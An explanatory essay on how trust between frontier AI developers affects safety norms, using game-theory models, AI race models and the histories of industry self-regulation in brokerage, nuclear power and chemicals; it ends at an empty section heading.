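# Trust between frontier AI developers and the spread or collapse of safety norms

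## What a safety norm is and why trust between rivals affects it

A frontier developer is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models of its time. In late 2026, the leading ones are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek compete with them.

A safety norm is a practice that frontier AI developers expect of one another, whether or not the law requires it. Testing a model for dangerous abilities before release is an example. Following most norms takes time or money, so a company that follows one while its rivals don't can fall behind. A company's safety practices therefore depend partly on what it expects its rivals to do. A norm can last without a law requiring it if companies expect one another to follow it. Without that trust, they may drop a practice they all would have preferred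 to keep.

### What norms cost

The main burden of outside testing is the time it takes. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that some outside evaluators see a model only after its release, some get less than a week beforehand, and some get more than 20 business days. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A longer test ties up employees who must oversee it and set up secure access, and it can delay the release, but a shorter test makes evaluators more likely to miss a dangerous ability.

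The US government has offered to do some of this testing itself. An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary framework for federal agencies to vet the most advanced models for up to a month before public release, as PBS reported in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The law firm Taft, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, points to a clause saying that the order creates no mandatory licence. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not read what a participating company had agreed to.

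Other norms cost money for as long as a model is in use. Since mid-2025 Anthropic has run classifiers, separate programs that detect and block output that could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that they make up close to 5% of the total cost of running some models. A year earlier, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that an early version added 23.7% to running costs, while raising the share of refused requests by only 0.38 percentage points. The two cost figures come from different models, so they are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that engineering can make a norm much cheaper.

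Holding a model back is the safety practice that most disadvantages a developer against its rivals. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to secure the model against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows its users' intentions and human values. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company was also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, which delayed some launches. Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are "rarely more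 than a few months apart", a remark that Lotz (2026) also quotes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. If a company's lead is three months, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of it. So far this is one company's decision, and it would become a norm only if developers came to expect it of each other.

### What a company may doubt in a rival

Deciding whether to trust a rival involves several questions. One is about intentions, since a company may doubt whether the rival's leaders care about safety or only talk about it for appearances. Frontier Voices, a website that collects statements by people in AI, reports that Amodei left OpenAI because he was not convinced the institution had "a real and serious conviction" about safety.

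A company may accept that its rival means well and still doubt its competence. Developers cannot fully explain how their models reach decisions or test them on every possible input, so a well-meaning company can overlook a danger. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) note in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that a company may fail to foresee the consequences of spending little on safety, and so break a norm unintentionally. The effect on a competitor is much the same as if the company had cheated.

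Trust also depends on whether a sincere and competent rival can keep its word once doing so puts it at a competitive disadvantage. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge never to train a model without adequate safety guarantees in advance. Frontier Voices quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, who told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A month earlier, Amodei had written that the commercial race would make it "increasingly hard to focus on addressing autonomy risks", the risks of AI systems acting on their own against human wishes. Lockwood reproduces the passage in online notes on the essay.

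These doubts need different remedies. A company can show that it is serious by giving up something valuable, and outside testers can check its competence. Good intentions and good tests help less against commercial pressure, which eases only when keeping the promise hurts the company less or breaking it hurts the company more.

### A game with two companies

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, use a simple game to connect trust with the decision to keep a safety norm. Two companies, A and B, each choose whether to "cooperate", which means taking the agreed precautions. They still compete over products, customers and research.

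With illustrative numbers added, A's payoffs are as follows, and B's mirror them.

| | B keeps the norm | B breaks the norm |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the norm | R = 4 | S = 0 |
| A breaks the norm | T = 3 | P = 2 |

The numbers illustrate the reasoning and are not estimates of what any real company gains or loses. Only their order matters. A does best when both companies keep the norm. Breaking it alone would give A a lead, but also a more dangerous product, unhappy employees and perhaps an accident that turns the public against the whole industry, so T is a little below R. A does worst when it keeps the norm alone, because it bears the burden and B moves ahead.

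A's exposure is what it loses by keeping a norm that its rival breaks. In the table, this is P − S. If B breaks the norm, A gets 2 by breaking it too and 0 by keeping it, so A's exposure is 2.

Let p be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will keep the norm. This is what trust means here. Suppose also that A gets a private reward b for keeping the norm whatever B does, for instance because good engineers prefer to work there. Keeping the norm is then worth pR + (1 − p)S + b to A on average, and breaking it is worth pT + (1 − p)P. A should keep the norm if the first sum is at least as large as the second, which rearranges to

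p(R − T) + b ≥ (1 − p)(P − S)

and then, provided the denominator is positive, to

p ≥ (P − S − b) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

The right-hand side is the least trust at which keeping the norm makes sense for A.

With no private reward, the threshold is (2 − 0) / (1 + 2), or 2/3. This is hard to reach if A has several separate doubts about B. Suppose A thinks it 90% likely that B is sincere, 90% likely that a sincere B is competent, and 80% likely that a sincere and competent B will hold out under commercial pressure. The product, p, is about 0.65, just under the threshold, so A breaks the norm even though it thinks rather well of B.

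B is making the same calculation about A. If both companies put the chance that the other will keep the norm above 2/3, they both keep it and get 4 each. If both put it below 2/3, they both break the norm and get 2 each. In either case, neither company gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate only if the other does. Trust decides which of the two outcomes the companies reach, and a rise or fall in trust can reinforce itself. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a plain-language companion to the paper, describes spirals in both directions. In a downward spiral, one company loses trust and stops cooperating, and others then stop as well. A race to the bottom is competition in which each company cuts safety effort because it expects its rivals to do so.

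If S rises from 0 to 1, A's loss from keeping the norm alone falls from 2 to 1. The threshold falls to 1 / (1 + 1), or 1/2, so the company that put its trust in B at 0.65 now keeps the norm, although its opinion of B has not changed. Cheaper safeguards can have this effect, as can rules about who may sell. OpenAI gives the example of a European directive that kept electronics made with lead solder off the EU market. A manufacturer that switched to lead-free solder had little to fear from competitors that didn't, because they could not sell their goods there.

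### When rewards replace trust

If S is again 0 and the private reward b is 2, the threshold becomes (2 − 2) / 3 = 0. A then needs no trust in B to keep the norm, because A loses nothing by keeping it even if B is certain to break it, and gains if there is any chance that B will keep it. This is the race to the top, a form of competition in which a company's good practice wins it staff, customers or reputation, so rivals copy the practice.

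In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how hiring can spread good practices between companies. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a good practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media. He also calls the race to the bottom "very real" and presents the race to the top as a counterweight.

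In the game, it matters little if a reward of this kind disappears once rivals copy the practice and it no longer sets anyone apart. Suppose A receives the 2 only when it keeps the norm alone, which is when it needs the reward. This raises S from 0 to 2 and removes A's exposure, so the threshold is still zero.

It is harder to say whether real rewards are large enough. Amodei heads a company whose strategy depends on the claim, and he does not say how many cases there are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but points out that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise what Anthropic is proud of, so rivals may get a false idea of what matters to recruits. Investors seemed to approve of the delay in November, when Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% after the announcement, as Nolan reported. But the rise may have had little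 to do with safety. It was one morning's trading in a newly listed stock, and rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend.

A safety practice is also rewarded only if someone can see it and cares about it. Customers notice when a product is unreliable, but they are poorly placed to judge whether a model would help a stranger make a weapon, and most of the people such a weapon would harm are not customers. Askell and colleagues argue that market forces may leave AI companies spending too little on safety because buyers lack information and much of the harm falls on third parties. Drug companies also compete hard to be first, but Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason they do not race to the bottom is that regulation, liability and the market make them bear more of the cost of unsafe products.

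### When trust cannot help

For some norms, a company may do best by breaking the norm while its rival keeps it. If b returns to 0 and T rises from 3 to 5, keeping the norm is worth 4p to A, and breaking it is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 3p + 2. Keeping it would be worth more only if p were greater than 2, which is impossible because p is a probability. Even if A is certain that B will keep the norm, A gets 5 by breaking it and 4 by keeping it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by breaking the norm whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both kept it. Building trust between them, with everything else unchanged, would not give either company a reason to keep the norm.

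Amodei fears this for the bioweapon classifiers. Some other companies have adopted them, but nothing requires anyone to keep them, and a company that removed its own would save money at once while the added risk fell mostly on other people. So it matters a good deal whether a given norm is an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. The answer can differ between norms and change over time. Being first is worth more in a close race, which raises T. Askell and colleagues concede that the advantage of being first may be weak in AI, since later companies can learn from the leader's work. In that case, the temptation is smaller.

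Changing the payoffs can work where trust cannot. Fines, lawsuits or the loss of customers can bring T back below 4. A private reward, b, also works. With T at 5, the condition becomes p ≥ 2 − b, so a reward of 1 is enough only if A is certain that B will cooperate, and a reward of 2 is enough even with no trust. Repetition can also help, because a company that cheats may face retaliation later, and a repeated prisoner's dilemma can come to resemble an assurance game. Askell and colleagues add that very rapid AI progress would weaken this effect. If a single lead could decide the contest, there might be no later round in which to retaliate.

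The game simplifies by treating a norm as something a company either keeps or breaks, and by assuming that the rival can tell which. In practice, one company may give outside testers four days and another four weeks, and both can say that outsiders tested their models. The threshold also doesn't depend on whether the norm is good enough. Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's strategy for this reason. He argues that the company races towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, in order to lead on safety, and so draws its rivals into both the race to superintelligence and the race on safety. In his view, the "top" it sets is still "woefully inadequate". Amodei partly agrees, writing that a leading company can pull others upward with more force, but that being ahead also speeds up the field.

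Norms may spread between rivals in two ways. One is through competition that rewards companies for following them, which requires little or no trust but works only for practices that recruits, customers or investors can see and value. The other is joint action, in which companies that trust one another keep a norm together and press the rest to adopt it. They can do so by raising p, for example by opening their work to inspection, or by changing the payoffs, which are the other four of the five factors that Askell and colleagues list as favouring cooperation. Joint action gets harder with more than two companies, since a single developer that stays outside the shared standard may leave all the others exposed. On the classifiers, Amodei thinks no company can solve the problem alone. He expects that voluntary industry standards and outside checks may help, and that defence against biological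 weapons may eventually require government action.

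## Industry bodies in brokerage, nuclear power and chemicals, 1938 to 2013

Competitors in older industries also had to decide whether to trust one another to follow a costly standard. American stockbrokers, nuclear power operators and chemical makers each set up a standards body, which makes common rules for an industry and may test, audit or discipline its members. The results were very different. AI companies later drew on these examples. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on the brokers' one, and in 2026 the leading developers planned a common standards body for AI.

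### Brokerage

American investment firms formed a trade group in 1912 to raise standards in their business. It had no power to enforce them, and many members preferred it that way, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience*. The Great Depression persuaded a few influential members that they needed rules with legal force. They got them under a 1933 New Deal law that let industries write binding codes, but the Supreme Court struck that law down in 1935. The group then worked with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets, on a bill to give its rules legal force again. Congress passed it in 1938 as the Maloney Act.

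The act let brokers who traded outside the stock exchanges form associations to regulate their own members under SEC supervision. FINRA's *Our History* explains that this let Congress avoid enlarging the SEC at the taxpayer's expense. The act's framers expected several associations, but for decades there was only one for brokers, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). It registered in August 1939 and had 2,616 member firms by the end of that year. In 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to become the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

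Membership was voluntary at first, but members could trade with one another at wholesale prices, while outsiders paid the same prices as the public. The SEC Historical Society calls this "government-sanctioned cartelization". In the two-company game, the members' discount is a private reward, b, that comes from the law and so doesn't depend on what customers or recruits notice. Since 1983 nearly every firm that trades securities with the public has had to belong, so a firm that FINRA expels loses most of its business.

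Under the U.S. Code, the association must discipline members who break its rules or the securities laws, with penalties from censure and fines to expulsion. It may not fix commissions or minimum profits, or burden competition more than the law's purposes require. In 1942 the SEC disallowed an NASD rule that set a minimum level of capital to weed out less reputable firms, because the act required the association to be open to the whole industry. In 1945 the SEC ruled that the NASD had no authority to enforce agreements on minimum prices. A body that can punish competitors can also use that power to keep prices high or exclude newcomers, and an AI standards body would carry the same risk.

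FINRA uses its powers often. In 2024 it filed 730 disciplinary actions, ordered firms and individuals to pay fines and give up improper gains totaling $75.6 million, expelled four firms and barred 182 people, according to FINRA's *Key Statistics*. It oversees more than 3,200 firms, according to InvestmentNews's *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers*. The number of cases has been falling, which could mean better conduct or softer enforcement. Brian Rubin, a lawyer who helped compile the figures, attributed the fall partly to a strong stock market and said that FINRA had been resolving more problems with firms informally.

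Critics of the NASD's early years called it amateurish. Unpaid committees of brokers ran it, and by 1947 its staff could examine only a third of members' main offices each year. It did not have full-time examiners in every district until 1962, when the SEC tightened its oversight. The following year, an SEC study concluded that the NASD relied too much on its committees and badly lacked professional management.

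A more serious criticism was that the members had captured their own regulator. In 1996 the SEC found that the NASD had failed to oversee Nasdaq, the stock market it then owned. The SEC's report devotes a section to the "undue influence" of market makers, the dealers who quote prices for buying and selling a stock. To settle the case, the NASD accepted 14 undertakings, including substantial public representation in its governance. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that in November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let industry representatives outnumber public ones on its board again. FINRA argues that giving up Nasdaq in 2006 removed the conflict of interest behind the old scandal, and that professional staff now decide on enforcement. That conflict has gone, but under the proposal the firms that FINRA disciplines would still hold most of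 the board seats apart from the chief executive's.

### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. Before the end of the year, the utilities that ran America's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), argued that the accident had shown them how much they depended on one another. An accident at the worst-run plant might turn the public and the government against nuclear power altogether, which would hurt even the best-run plants. Each operator therefore had a selfish reason to care how the others ran their reactors.

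INPO gave the operators a way to act on that interest. About every two years, a team of its staff and engineers from other utilities visits each plant, watches people at work, checks records and grades the plant. INPO does not make the grades public, but it discloses them at a yearly meeting of the utilities' chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face the people whose businesses the plant endangers. A poor grade also carries a financial penalty, because the utilities' jointly owned insurer requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

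INPO could use persuasion most of the time because operators knew that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can close a plant, might step in if persuasion failed. King and Lenox note in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that INPO has twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. They quote Rees's description of the agency as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

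Rees judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. Rees's book draws on more than a hundred interviews and describes safety practices before Three Mile Island as appalling. Interviews can show how the pressure worked, but it is harder to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused. Virtually every operator joined, so there were no outsiders for comparison, and the NRC was tightening its own rules at the same time.

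The operators also had less to lose by trusting one another than most competitors do. Many utilities were the only seller of electricity in their area and charged prices that state regulators set to cover their costs, so they could spend more on safety without losing customers to a utility that spent less.

### Chemicals

In the chemical industry too, one company's failures could harm the others. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Industry polls found that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created the Responsible Care programme and required all its members to adopt it.

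Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but companies chose their own targets. The pollution code called for continuing reductions in waste without specifying their size. As King and Lenox point out, a company could comply by phasing out a solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but by the time of the study it had never done so. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The lack of expulsions was partly due to antitrust law, which often limits how competitors may punish one another.

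A scheme like this invites adverse selection, in which poor performers join for the sake of the reputation. Suppose, for illustration, that membership costs 2 in dues and paperwork. The badge is worth 3 to a dirty company, which has critics to placate, but only 1 to a clean company, so only the dirty company joins. If auditors refuse the badge to heavy polluters, the dirty company would have to spend another 4 on cleaning up and would no longer gain by joining. The badge would then be good evidence of clean production, so it may be worth 3 to the clean company, which would join. Checks can therefore change who joins as well as how members behave. Without checks there is also moral hazard, the risk that members make less effort once the badge protects them from criticism.

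King and Lenox tested whether dirtier companies were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, and whether members improved faster than non-members. They used the emissions that American factories must report to the government, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with those expected of a facility of its size in its branch of the industry.

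Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than similar companies when the programme began. They were also larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals, so they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Adverse selection is one explanation, but the association had made Responsible Care compulsory for existing members, so the pattern may partly reflect who already belonged to the association. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join later or that clean ones left.

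Membership did not seem to help. In the main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members relative to their branch of the industry. The gap was no longer statistically significant in a stricter analysis that controlled for lasting differences between companies. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that the programme had failed to speed up improvement than that it had slowed it down. Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox credited the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

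A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), dealt more directly with the problem that companies choose whether to join. It followed 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001, and looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant being measured. An earlier draft gives the example of a company under local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. The clean-up makes it cheaper for the company to join Responsible Care, and joining also brings in its Louisiana plant, where nothing else has changed. Comparing plants like the Louisiana one with similar plants outside the programme helps to isolate the effect of membership. The method assumes that a clean-up in New Jersey does not itself make it much easier to cut pollution in Louisiana.

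Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase equals roughly four years of progress. Its exact size is uncertain. In the draft, which used a smaller sample and measured pollution per employee, some analyses showed increases of 7% to 9% and others showed no clear change. None of these average estimates suggests that the programme reduced pollution.

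The programme did better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that members' safety improved. One plausible reason is that an explosion destroys a company's own equipment and attracts wide attention, whereas routine pollution costs the company little and is easy to overlook. A weak scheme may be enough to maintain a norm that companies already have good reasons to keep.

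By 2002 the association was replacing Responsible Care's old codes with a new management system and had added a security programme with outside verification. It later required members to obtain independent certification. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore direct their warning at schemes that resemble the earlier version.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

| | Brokerage | Nuclear power | Chemicals before 2002 |
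|---|---|---|---|
| Can members see violations? | Yes, through examinations of firms' records | Yes, through plant inspections | Rarely, since companies assessed themselves |
| Can they punish them? | Yes, with fines and expulsion | Yes, through peer pressure and insurance | In theory, but they expelled nobody |
| Do they share the damage? | Partly | Yes, heavily | Yes, through the industry's reputation |
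| Does a government stand behind the body? | Yes, the SEC | Yes, the NRC | No agency enforced the codes |

Shared damage gave chemical companies good reason to worry about one another's conduct, but they could not see that conduct clearly or do much about it. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in the result. The NRC was such an outsider for INPO.

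An AI standards body would have more trouble detecting violations than FINRA or INPO does. FINRA can compare a broker's books with records of its trades, and an INPO team can watch a control room. AI evaluators have no equally settled way to show that a model is safe, and a company may break a norm while training a model that outsiders have never seen. It would help to have few companies to watch, because a small staff could know each of them well.

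But the small number of AI companies makes punishment harder. FINRA expelled 19 firms between 2020 and 2024, and thousands remained. An AI body with five or six members that expelled one would lose much of its authority and leave a developer outside the shared standard. That developer could keep selling its models unless the law or its customers required membership. Fines would have to be much larger than FINRA's, which totaled $75.6 million for all firms and individuals in 2024, a small sum for a leading AI company.

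AI companies would share the damage from a disaster if it led to strict regulation of them all. But they compete for the same customers, which the nuclear utilities mostly did not, so a smaller accident at one company might send business to its rivals. This gives them less reason to help a struggling competitor and leaves them more exposed.

Foreign AI developers are a further difficulty. Brokers who want American customers generally have to follow American rules, and a utility cannot move its reactor abroad. But a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek can publish a model for anyone to download without joining an American body. Nuclear operators formed a world association in 1989, after Chernobyl, but no global regulator with the power to close a plant backs it.

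The United States has no equivalent of the SEC or the NRC for AI, and federal testing is voluntary. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) argued that a voluntary code is only as strong as its weakest member, and recommended enforceable AI standards under government supervision. Its models were FINRA and the North American electricity industry's reliability body, which sets rules to prevent blackouts under a federal regulator.

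The older bodies also had much more time to correct their mistakes. The NASD was more than twenty years old before it had full-time examiners in every district, and Responsible Care ran for over a decade before it required outside certification. INPO can visit a plant every two years because reactors change slowly. Frontier developers can release several generations of models in that time, so their standards body would have to revise its tests continually and judge a new model within weeks.

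## Models of AI races and the conditions for cooperation, 2013 to 2020

Nuclear operators and chemical makers set up their industry schemes only after serious accidents. People worried about advanced AI did not want to wait for a disaster, so they tried to predict how a race between developers would go. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a small mathematical model of such a race. In the model, the race can become more dangerous as competitors know more about one another's progress, which complicates the idea that rivals can build trust by being open.

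### A race with one winner

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest value of c − s finishes first, so a less capable team can beat a more capable one by taking fewer precautions.

The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Here e stands for enmity, or how much a team minds losing. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

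The maximum capability, μ, determines how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. If μ is 10, the teams' capabilities typically differ by several points, and a team gains only 1 point by dropping every precaution. If μ is 0.1, the most reckless team almost always wins.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

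Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. This was close to the state of AI research in 2013, in the view of Armstrong and colleagues, because teams knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing to an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − e). The difference is se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team's own AI is now more likely to fail if it wins, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

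s = μ / (en)

or the teams choose s = 1 if μ is larger than en. Safety falls as teams become more numerous or more hostile, and it rises as skill counts for more.

If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', it chooses

s = c / (en − e + 1)

again up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams can afford to be careful, while weak ones gamble. The danger is greatest when even the best team is weak.

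If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap between the best two teams, Δ, matters. To overtake the leader, the second team would have to choose a safety level lower than the leader's by Δ. That would be worth s − Δ to it, compared with s(1 − e) for letting the leader win. The leader picks the highest safety level at which the second team has no reason to overtake, which is

s = Δ / e

up to 1. A leader that is far ahead can be careful, but a leader with a rival close behind cannot.

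### Why knowing more can raise the risk

If there are two teams, with e = 1 and μ = 2, and neither knows its own capability or the other's, then s = 2 / (1 × 2) = 1. Both teams take every precaution, and the chance of a disaster is zero.

If each of the two developers knows only its own capability, c, it chooses a safety level, s, equal to c/2. Capabilities are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 2, so the winner's capability, the higher of the two, averages 4/3. The winner's safety level therefore averages 2/3, and the chance of a disaster is 1/3.

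If each developer knows both developers' capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. Averaged over all possible leads, the chance of a disaster is 5/12, or about 42%.

The teams are equally capable in all three cases, and only their knowledge differs. A team that knows nothing has to choose one level of safety for every situation, and lowering that level would endanger the races it would have won anyway. A team that knows it is weak would probably lose if it were careful, so it gives up little by taking risks. A team that knows it is narrowly ahead has to cut precautions to stay ahead.

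The same formulas, with μ still at 2, give these chances of a disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

There are exceptions. When teams are moderately friendly and skill counts for little, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 0.4, the chance of a disaster is 73% if everyone knows everyone's capability and 82% if each team knows only its own. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when capabilities are private and skill counts for a lot, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the best of many teams is unlikely to be weak.

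Armstrong and colleagues thought enmity was the easiest of these factors to change. They suggested building trust between groups, sharing discoveries and merging projects, which would also reduce the number of teams. They were less sure what to do about information, because keeping capabilities secret can make trust harder to build.

However, this warning is about information on capability. The teams in the model learn how advanced their rivals are, but they cannot make promises or show that they have kept them. So the result does not imply that companies should hide their safety practices from one another.

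### Where ordinary incentives fall short

In 2019, Askell and colleagues asked why AI companies would need to cooperate at all. They pointed to weaknesses in the market, such as poorly informed buyers, and saw reasons to doubt that courts and regulators would make the companies careful enough.

A court can make a company pay only for harm that someone can trace to it. If AI systems gradually destroy people's trust in what they read online, it may be impossible to hold any one developer responsible. A company also cannot pay more than it has. A developer worth $100 billion that caused $1 trillion of damage would lose at most $100 billion, so the threat of lawsuits would give it too little reason to prevent the worst disasters.

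Regulators without a detailed understanding of the technology may be too strict or too lenient. AI companies can also move abroad fairly easily, which tempts countries to compete by offering lighter rules. If progress were very rapid, one company might get so far ahead that neither customers nor courts could discipline it.

Some companies wanted regulation. Microsoft, for instance, warned that governments and businesses could use facial recognition to invade people's privacy or suppress political speech. A company that paid for safeguards might never recover the cost, so Microsoft asked for a law requiring every developer to have them.

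### Five factors that favour cooperation

When law and markets are too weak, companies may still cooperate to keep a safety norm. Askell and colleagues list five factors that make this more likely, and each corresponds to a term in the two-company game. With the game's original numbers, company A needs to be at least 2/3 sure that company B will keep the norm. The last column gives the minimum trust A needs after the term for each factor changes.

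| Factor | What it means for A | Change in the game | Least trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | B seems more likely to keep the norm | p rises | 2/3 |
| Shared upside | A gains more when both keep it | R rises from 4 to 5 | 1/2 |
| Low exposure | A loses less by keeping it alone | S rises from 0 to 1 | 1/2 |
| Low advantage | A gains less by breaking it alone | T falls from 3 to 2 | 1/2 |
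| Shared downside | A suffers more when both break it | P falls from 2 to 1 | 1/2 |

Higher trust does not change the threshold but makes A more likely to reach it. With these numbers, the other changes each happen to lower the threshold by the same amount.

A shared downside helps cooperation less than it seems to. Fear of a race lowers P, A's payoff when both developers break the norm, and so makes A less willing to join one. But a catastrophe caused by B would harm A even if A had been careful, so the same fear would also lower S, A's payoff when only B breaks the norm. If P and S fell by the same amount, A's exposure would be unchanged, and A would need less trust only if it also feared causing a disaster by breaking the norm alone.

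Askell and colleagues proposed four strategies to strengthen the five factors. One is to correct mistaken beliefs, such as that companies' interests are more opposed than they are. Companies also benefit from knowing that their rivals share their worries. They cite the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, whose many signatories pledged to avoid an arms race.

Companies can also work together on research that everyone needs, including safety techniques, common tests and defences against faked media. They did little of this in 2019, partly because it was hard to separate research from secret product plans, and any joint work had to comply with antitrust law.

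They also recommended opening more of AI development to outside scrutiny. A company could explain its decisions about releasing models, allow visitors into its laboratory, or pay people who find faults in its systems. Two companies could take turns opening up in small steps, so that neither risked much at any stage.

The remaining strategy is to reward good conduct and punish bad conduct through public praise and criticism, money, or the law. Early access to the newest computer chips could be one reward.

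Scrutiny can bring back the problem that Armstrong and colleagues described. Anyone who examines how a company tested its model will also learn how capable the model is. A rival that does this may discover that it is only just behind and cut its own precautions to catch up. An independent assessor who tells the rival only whether the company kept the norm could raise trust without revealing how capable the model is.

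### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made a promise meant to avoid a dangerous race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI gave the example of a project that was more likely than not to succeed within two years.

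In the 2013 model, a team that kept such a promise would have close to zero enmity towards any careful rival, because it would treat the rival's success as almost as good as its own. It would also leave the race, reducing the number of teams by one. The leader could then take more precautions without fearing that OpenAI would overtake it.

The Charter doesn't state who decides whether a project is value-aligned, by what test, or whether the project could appeal. OpenAI would presumably have judged for itself, although it would have had a strong commercial interest in finding that its rival didn't qualify. It is also unclear who would estimate the rival's chance of success, which would be hard without seeing the rival's unreleased models. "Assisting" could mean anything from sharing safety research to handing over staff and computers. OpenAI left such details to "case-by-case agreements".

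For these reasons, rivals could not rely much on the promise. A company deciding whether to slow down for safety could not know whether OpenAI would consider it safety-conscious, so it could not count on OpenAI to step aside. The Charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, on the grounds that advocacy alone would not give it enough influence.

In 2023, OpenAI repeated its promise to step aside in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, presenting it and a cap on investors' returns as parts of a structure designed to keep the company's incentives aligned with a good outcome. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new statement of what the company stands for. Euronews (2026) reported that Altman had dropped the promise from this statement. The Charter stayed on OpenAI's website with the promise included,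 so it is unclear whether the company considers itself bound.

### Claims that outsiders can check

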